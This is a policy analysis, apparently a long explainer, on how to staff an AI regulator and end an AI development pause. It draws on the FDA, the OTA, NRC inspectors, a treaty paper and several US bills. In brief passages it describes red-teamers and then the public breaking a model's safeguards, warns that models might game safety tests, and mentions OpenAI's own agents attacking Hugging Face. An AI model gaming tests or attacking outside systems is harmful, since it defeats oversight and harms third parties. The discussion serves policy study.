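Drug companies also pay for much of their own regulation, but the staff they fund work for the government. Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on ordinary appropriations and had too few reviewers, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge for applications, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees now cover about two thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs.

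The money sped up drug approvals. A 2002 GAO audit found that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The FDA now aims to decide 90 per cent of standard new drug applications within 10 months of accepting them for review, and 90 per cent of urgent ones within six.

Drug companies supported the fees because they cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it, and a shortage of reviewers cost them money. AI companies would have a similar reason to support a well-staffed agency if they needed its approval before releasing a model. Amodei's plan lets a company go ahead unless an agency objects, so a shortage of experts would not cost the companies money.

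The fees have built-in protections. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot choose its reviewer. The agency may collect the fees only if Congress provides a minimum amount of ordinary funding, so Congress cannot shift the whole cost to industry. FDA reviewers generally may not own shares in drug companies. A 2016 law lets the agency pay some scientists up to $400,000, well above the $290,000 limit that the Great American AI Act would set for CAISI.

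Industry still gains influence in less direct ways. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the companies. For the first ten years, the law barred the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on the market. The deadlines may have affected safety too. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data, and rushed reviews are not the only possible explanation. An AI agency that agreed to deadlines should at least be able to extend them when a test result is unclear.

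Many drug reviewers go on to work for the drug industry. A 2016 BMJ study followed doctors who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders at the FDA. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies. This does not prove that they had been lenient, since companies also want people who know how to satisfy a strict reviewer.

Fees did not fully protect the FDA from the staff cuts of 2025. The health department announced in March that the agency would lose about 3,500 staff. The department spared drug reviewers but cut many of their support staff. The current fee programme expires at the end of September 2027, so the new Congress will have to renew it.

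A fee at the FDA's level could pay for an AI corps without much difficulty. The middle version of the 200-person corps would cost $77 million a year, which the fees from about 16 or 17 model reviews would cover at $4.7 million each. An annual charge on each company would bring in steadier income, because it would not fall if a pause stopped new models.

### Advice without power

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972, shows what experts can do without regulatory power. Its core staff of fewer than 200 relied on outside contractors and panels of specialists for each study. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, or 33 a year, according to Transformer. The heads of congressional committees requested the reports, and a board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them.

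Some of these reports were influential. In 1983 the OTA examined the research on lie detectors and found little evidence to support using them to screen employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them this way. The OTA also angered supporters of President Reagan's missile defence plan when it published a paper in 1984 that said the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy.

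Bipartisan control kept the OTA going for two decades, but in 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress, which wanted to cut spending, stopped its funding. Transformer puts the office's last budget at $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money. The saving was tiny, but the OTA had few defenders outside Congress because no company needed its approval to sell anything.

Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent today would cost closer to $100 million a year. It would also have to work faster, because major OTA studies often took more than a year. At the recent rate, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow at least eightfold in that time.

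### What gave the experts influence?

Each of these staffs had some of the conditions that helped experts do their work, and none had all of them.

| Experts | Access | Main source of money | Limits on tenure or outside interests | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIS officers | Usually by invitation from a state | Congress | Two-year term | Nobody |
| NRC resident inspectors | Legal right, like an employee's | Fees from plant operators, which Congress must approve | Usually 10 years at one plant | The NRC, which can close a plant |
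| Boeing's FAA delegates | Full, as employees | Boeing | No fixed term | The FAA, if it hears of a problem |
| FDA drug reviewers | Legal right to trial data and factory inspections | Company fees and Congress | Limits on owning drug company shares | The FDA, which must approve a drug before sale |
| OTA analysts | Mostly public evidence and volunteers | Congress | None on analysts | Nobody |

Access seems necessary, but it was not enough at Boeing, where the most knowledgeable people were the least free to speak. Fees do not guarantee stability either. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but the White House can still propose to shrink the agency.

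A duty to respond probably matters most. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a reviewer's doubts hold up the product until someone addresses them. At Davis-Besse, the reactor kept running unless the regulator acted. A duty to respond makes an official take responsibility for the decision, but it doesn't guarantee a good one. The FDA has sometimes approved drugs that its advisers opposed.

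The evidence for limiting tenure is weaker. The NRC kept its seven-year cap for 28 years, but the near-disaster at Davis-Besse happened while the cap was in force, and the agency relaxed it without strong evidence about how it affected objectivity. The week that inspectors spend at another site each year may do as much good with less disruption, because they can see how a different plant handles the same problem.

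### How far does this apply to AI?

The pay gap is wider in AI than in most of these fields. A researcher who earns $1.5 million makes nearly four times the FDA's special maximum. Even if Congress copied the FDA's pay limit, companies could still outbid the government most of the time. The EIS is a more promising model for recruitment, because it offers young people early responsibility and training they can't easily get elsewhere. An AI corps could offer something similar if its members could study several companies' frontier models, which nobody inside one company can do.

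Skills also go out of date much faster in AI than in nuclear power. Nilsen gives the average age of an American nuclear plant as about 42 years, so what a resident inspector learns about a plant can stay useful for a whole tour. OpenAI released three new models in September 2026 alone. An evaluator's knowledge of how the company keeps its records and whom to ask would stay useful for years, but many of the tests would go out of date sooner. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that many NRC staff rely on personal reminders to keep up with their refresher training. If an AI corps handled training this way, its inspectors would soon be unable to understand the models they inspect.

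The FDA's timetable would be hard to apply to frontier AI. A ten-month review would last longer than the time between many model releases, so it would slow development considerably, whether or not Congress intended that. A shorter review would need evaluators who had followed the model during training, as resident inspectors follow a nuclear plant, instead of first seeing it once it was finished.

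Having few companies to oversee also makes it easier to post and rotate staff. The NRC has to fill posts near reactors all over the country, often in places where few engineers want to live. Most frontier developers have offices in the San Francisco area, so an evaluator could move from one company to another every year or two without moving house. This rotation would limit capture and keep skills broad. But each evaluator would also learn the secrets of several rivals, which strengthens the case for making the evaluators federal employees.

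## What would allow a pause to end?

Unlike a pause with a fixed end date, a pause that lasts until AI is safe enough requires experts who can judge its safety, so anyone who proposes one is also proposing to find those experts. Exit conditions fall into five broad types.

| Exit condition | Who decides | On what evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody | The calendar | Developers prepare for a rush, and AI may be no safer |
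| Working regulator | The government that staffs it | Filled posts and published rules | Posts stay empty, or the rules are weak |
| Safety standard met | An agency or technical body | Tests, audits and research results | Developers or models game the tests |
| Scientific consensus | A panel, or scientists at large | Expert opinion | People dispute the choice of experts or the question |
| Public consent | Voters or legislators | Votes and polls | The public accepts a danger it can't see, or rejects something safe |

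A pause can combine several of these, as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence does with scientific consensus and public support.

### Treaties rarely say what success looks like

Advocates have written much more about what a pause should restrict than about how it should end. One exception is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper that looks for precedents in nine arms-control and environmental treaties. None of them sets a goal that would end the treaty once met. They mostly set out how a country may leave. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, by giving two years' notice, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

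Finke imagines a pause in which NATO's members and China agree to cap the computation used in training. He grades seven possible conditions for ending it on how accurately they track the danger, how easily countries could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. He thinks accuracy matters most. The grades are his own judgements, but they show the central difficulty, which is that no condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A fixed date is easy to verify but barely tracks the danger. "Progress in preparedness", which covers safety research and society's defences, tracks the danger best but is harder to verify.

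### Could anyone certify that AI is safe enough?

One possible standard is that skilled attackers fail to make a model produce harmful output. Finke cites a system that went through 3,000 hours of such testing. Testers got some harmful answers, but nobody got them on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A regulator that had relied on the first result would have lifted the pause too early.

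That test covers misuse by people. A standard for models that might act against their developers could require researchers to explain a model's outputs with a complete list of the concepts it uses internally. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise test. A regulator could also require a mathematical proof that a model will stay within set limits, but many AI researchers think such proofs are out of reach for powerful systems.

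A long period without accidents would be a poor condition for ending a pause. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so someone who wanted the pause to last could stage another. A year without accidents would also be little evidence of how safe the more powerful models built after the pause would be.

Governments could let a panel of scientists decide whether to end the pause, but they would still have to choose what to ask the panel. If they asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years, they might reject the answer because they weighed unemployment or military risks differently. A narrower question, such as whether a particular safety method works, would be easier to answer but might not address the danger.

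Consensus is also a long way off. Between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers now see at least a 10 per cent chance of roughly extinction-level outcomes. If consensus meant that no more than a tenth of researchers held this view, about three quarters or more of those who now hold it would have to change their minds.

Another possible condition is public consent, which concerns who should accept the risk. Sanders's data centre bill in the U.S. Senate comes closest to requiring it, because the laws that ended the construction halt would have to give communities a say over new sites. But a town can approve a data centre without having any view on superintelligence. Voters need an honest account of the danger before their consent means much, so this condition depends on experts too.

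### A date first, and conditions later

Finke recommends a compromise in which countries would limit training for five years and set up an organisation at the start to propose exit conditions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

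Finke borrows this from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research before they knew what to restrict. They agreed to binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, he would reverse the order, imposing restrictions first and setting the conditions for lifting them later.

The plan gives experts time to learn what would make a good condition for ending the pause. Its weakness is that both the condition and any extension of the limits need agreement, so a country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the limits to lapse. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of members could be enough, though countries outside the group might then refuse to join.

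A fixed compute threshold would also become less effective over five years. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit would let developers legally match today's frontier models after about 4.2 years, before Finke's new organisation had to finish its work. The members would need experts to tighten the limit well before anyone asked them to relax it.

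Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building. This assumes an outsider could add computing power undetected. If members could track chips reliably, they could detect the threat early and allow a longer notice period.

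### The Ban Act waits for a department

Sanders and Casar take a similar approach within one country. Their pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was "up and running" and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

This condition requires the government to be ready, but does not require AI to have become any safer. That is defensible, because the department would then review companies individually and could still refuse a dangerous project after the general pause had ended. But how well this works would depend on the quality of rules that nobody has written yet, which is presumably why Finke declines to grade this kind of condition for accuracy or verifiability.

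If "up and running" means fully staffed, the department might never qualify. A corps of 200 people on four-year terms would have about 46 posts empty at any time if it started recruiting only when someone left and each replacement took 11 months to hire and clear. Congress could avoid this by listing the tasks the department must be able to do, such as testing a model for cyberattack skills, instead of requiring a headcount.

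### How long would the pause last?

Suppose the department needs 9 months to hire its staff, 12 to write its rules and 6 to complete its first reviews. Done one after another, these steps would take 27 months. The general pause would end in month 21, when the rules were ready, but no company could start work until the department had approved it.

The stages could overlap. If the first recruits began drafting in month 3, the rules would be ready in month 15. If reviewers used the draft rules to start on companies' plans in month 12, they could finish in month 18. The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions.

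| Assumption | Rules ready (month) | First approval (month) |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage waits for the one before | 21 | 27 |
| Stages overlap as described | 15 | 18 |
| Government hires the staff before the pause | 12 | 18 |
| Half the funding, with every stage taking twice as long | 42 | 54 |
| Full funding, but rules take 4 years | 57 | 63 |

In 2009 GAO found that 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average, so the last row is less extreme than it looks. Congress could set a shorter deadline, but companies could still sue over the rules, and the law would have to specify whether the pause would resume if a court struck them down.

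New models would be released later still. Training one like Astra takes four to six months, so even on the 27-month schedule a company would finish in about month 31 to 33. It would then need final approval before release, so the pause could easily keep new frontier models off the market for three years.

### Too little money, or too much hurry

Congress sets budgets every year in separate laws, so a later majority could prolong the pause by underfunding the department, without voting to extend it. The Senate could do the same by refusing to confirm a secretary. Republican senators did something similar to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. They refused to confirm any director unless Congress weakened the agency, and for nearly six months after it opened in July 2011 it could not fully supervise payday lenders and other firms outside banking. President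 Obama then bypassed the Senate to appoint a director.

Supporters of a long halt would have a reason to leave the department's posts empty, while the companies would press for a department that opened quickly and required little of them. A $3 billion computing cluster that lasts four years loses about $2 million in value a day. Its owners could recover some of that by serving customers, but they would still want to train models.

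Weak rules could satisfy the Ban Act's condition because a rule can be clear without being strict. For example, the department could require every developer to file a risk assessment but set no standard for it. Such a rule would be quick to write and do almost nothing. Orlando Advocate quotes Sanders as wanting rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country", but in the sponsors' summary the scientists only advise. Congress could list the dangers the rules must cover and require the advisory board to publish its opinion of the rules before the pause ended.

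A gradual exit would also reduce the damage from a bad rule. Finke expects governments to raise a compute limit in steps. If the new department first allowed training runs of up to 10^26 operations, probably well below the compute used to train Astra, its reviewers could practise on models that were probably weaker than those already in use. They would find out whether their tests worked before anyone trained a new, more dangerous model.

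### A wait that an agency can extend

Amodei's proposed waiting period for much more capable models would end after 60 to 90 days unless a qualified agency extended it, rather than continuing until someone lifted it. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction.

The power to extend the wait is useful when the evidence is unclear, as it reportedly was for Astra's testers, because the agency could ask for another month without declaring the model dangerous. But if the agency could keep extending the wait without naming the test it was waiting for, a short delay could become an indefinite pause. A law could limit the number of extensions and require the agency to publish a reason for each one.

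The agency would also have to keep up with the pace of model releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. If each had started a 60-day wait, all four waits would have overlapped. Most of the models might not count as "much more capable", but someone would have to decide that quickly. A body the size of the UK AI Security Institute could probably manage several reviews at once. A much smaller one might have to let some waits expire with reviews unfinished, or extend them to finish.

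### Which should come first?

Sanders and Casar want to pause AI development first. On the timeline above, a department starting from nothing would need 21 months to hire people and write rules. If development continued during that time, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 38-fold if it kept doubling every four months, as it has recently, or eightfold if it doubled every seven months. During a pause, new regulators could study models that weren't changing, and the delay would affect every company at once.

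Others would hire staff first because a pause is hard to draft or police without experts. The sponsors of the Ban Act had to rewrite their definition of superintelligence within three weeks, which gives this view some support. But a pause needs experts most at its end, and they don't all have to be in place on the first day. Inspectors can count chips and check large training runs with fewer specialists than it takes to judge whether a new model is safe.

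The bill closest to a staff-first plan is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers who did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI welcomes that deadline in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, although it wants a halt.

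Ninety days is less time than a federal agency usually takes to fill one job, so the department would have to borrow people from the national laboratories it runs. Congress would then need to pass another law to act on the recommendation.

Supporters of the third position would build expertise without a pause and stop only systems that prove dangerous. Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act draft relies on CAISI and licensed auditors. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a penalty of $1 million per violation, which is small next to a $3 billion cluster. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would add an emergency power. It would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most advanced models and let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so, according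 to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

Using emergency orders instead of a general halt would let useful development continue, and governments would not have to decide when it would be safe to end a halt. But an emergency order works only if officials learn about the danger in time, and in July even OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Switching off a model in one company's data centre would also do little about copies elsewhere.

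Blaze Media's *Bern notice* doubts that Washington could do any of this well. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025 but concedes that such comparisons do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its stronger objection is that politicians would decide which systems could proceed. The White House's removal of CAISI's director after four days makes that plausible. A short pause with a fixed end date would give officials the least discretion, but Congress would have to accept that the pause might end before the experts were ready.

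Hiring first may be more feasible than pausing first, because President Trump can veto a pause until January 2029 but his administration has asked for more money for CAISI. Congress could use the two years before then to hire evaluators and have them draft review methods. On the timeline above, a later pause would last 18 months instead of 27 if the staff were already in place, and less if draft rules were also ready. The risk is that AI reaches a dangerous level before 2029, while nobody has the power to pause it.
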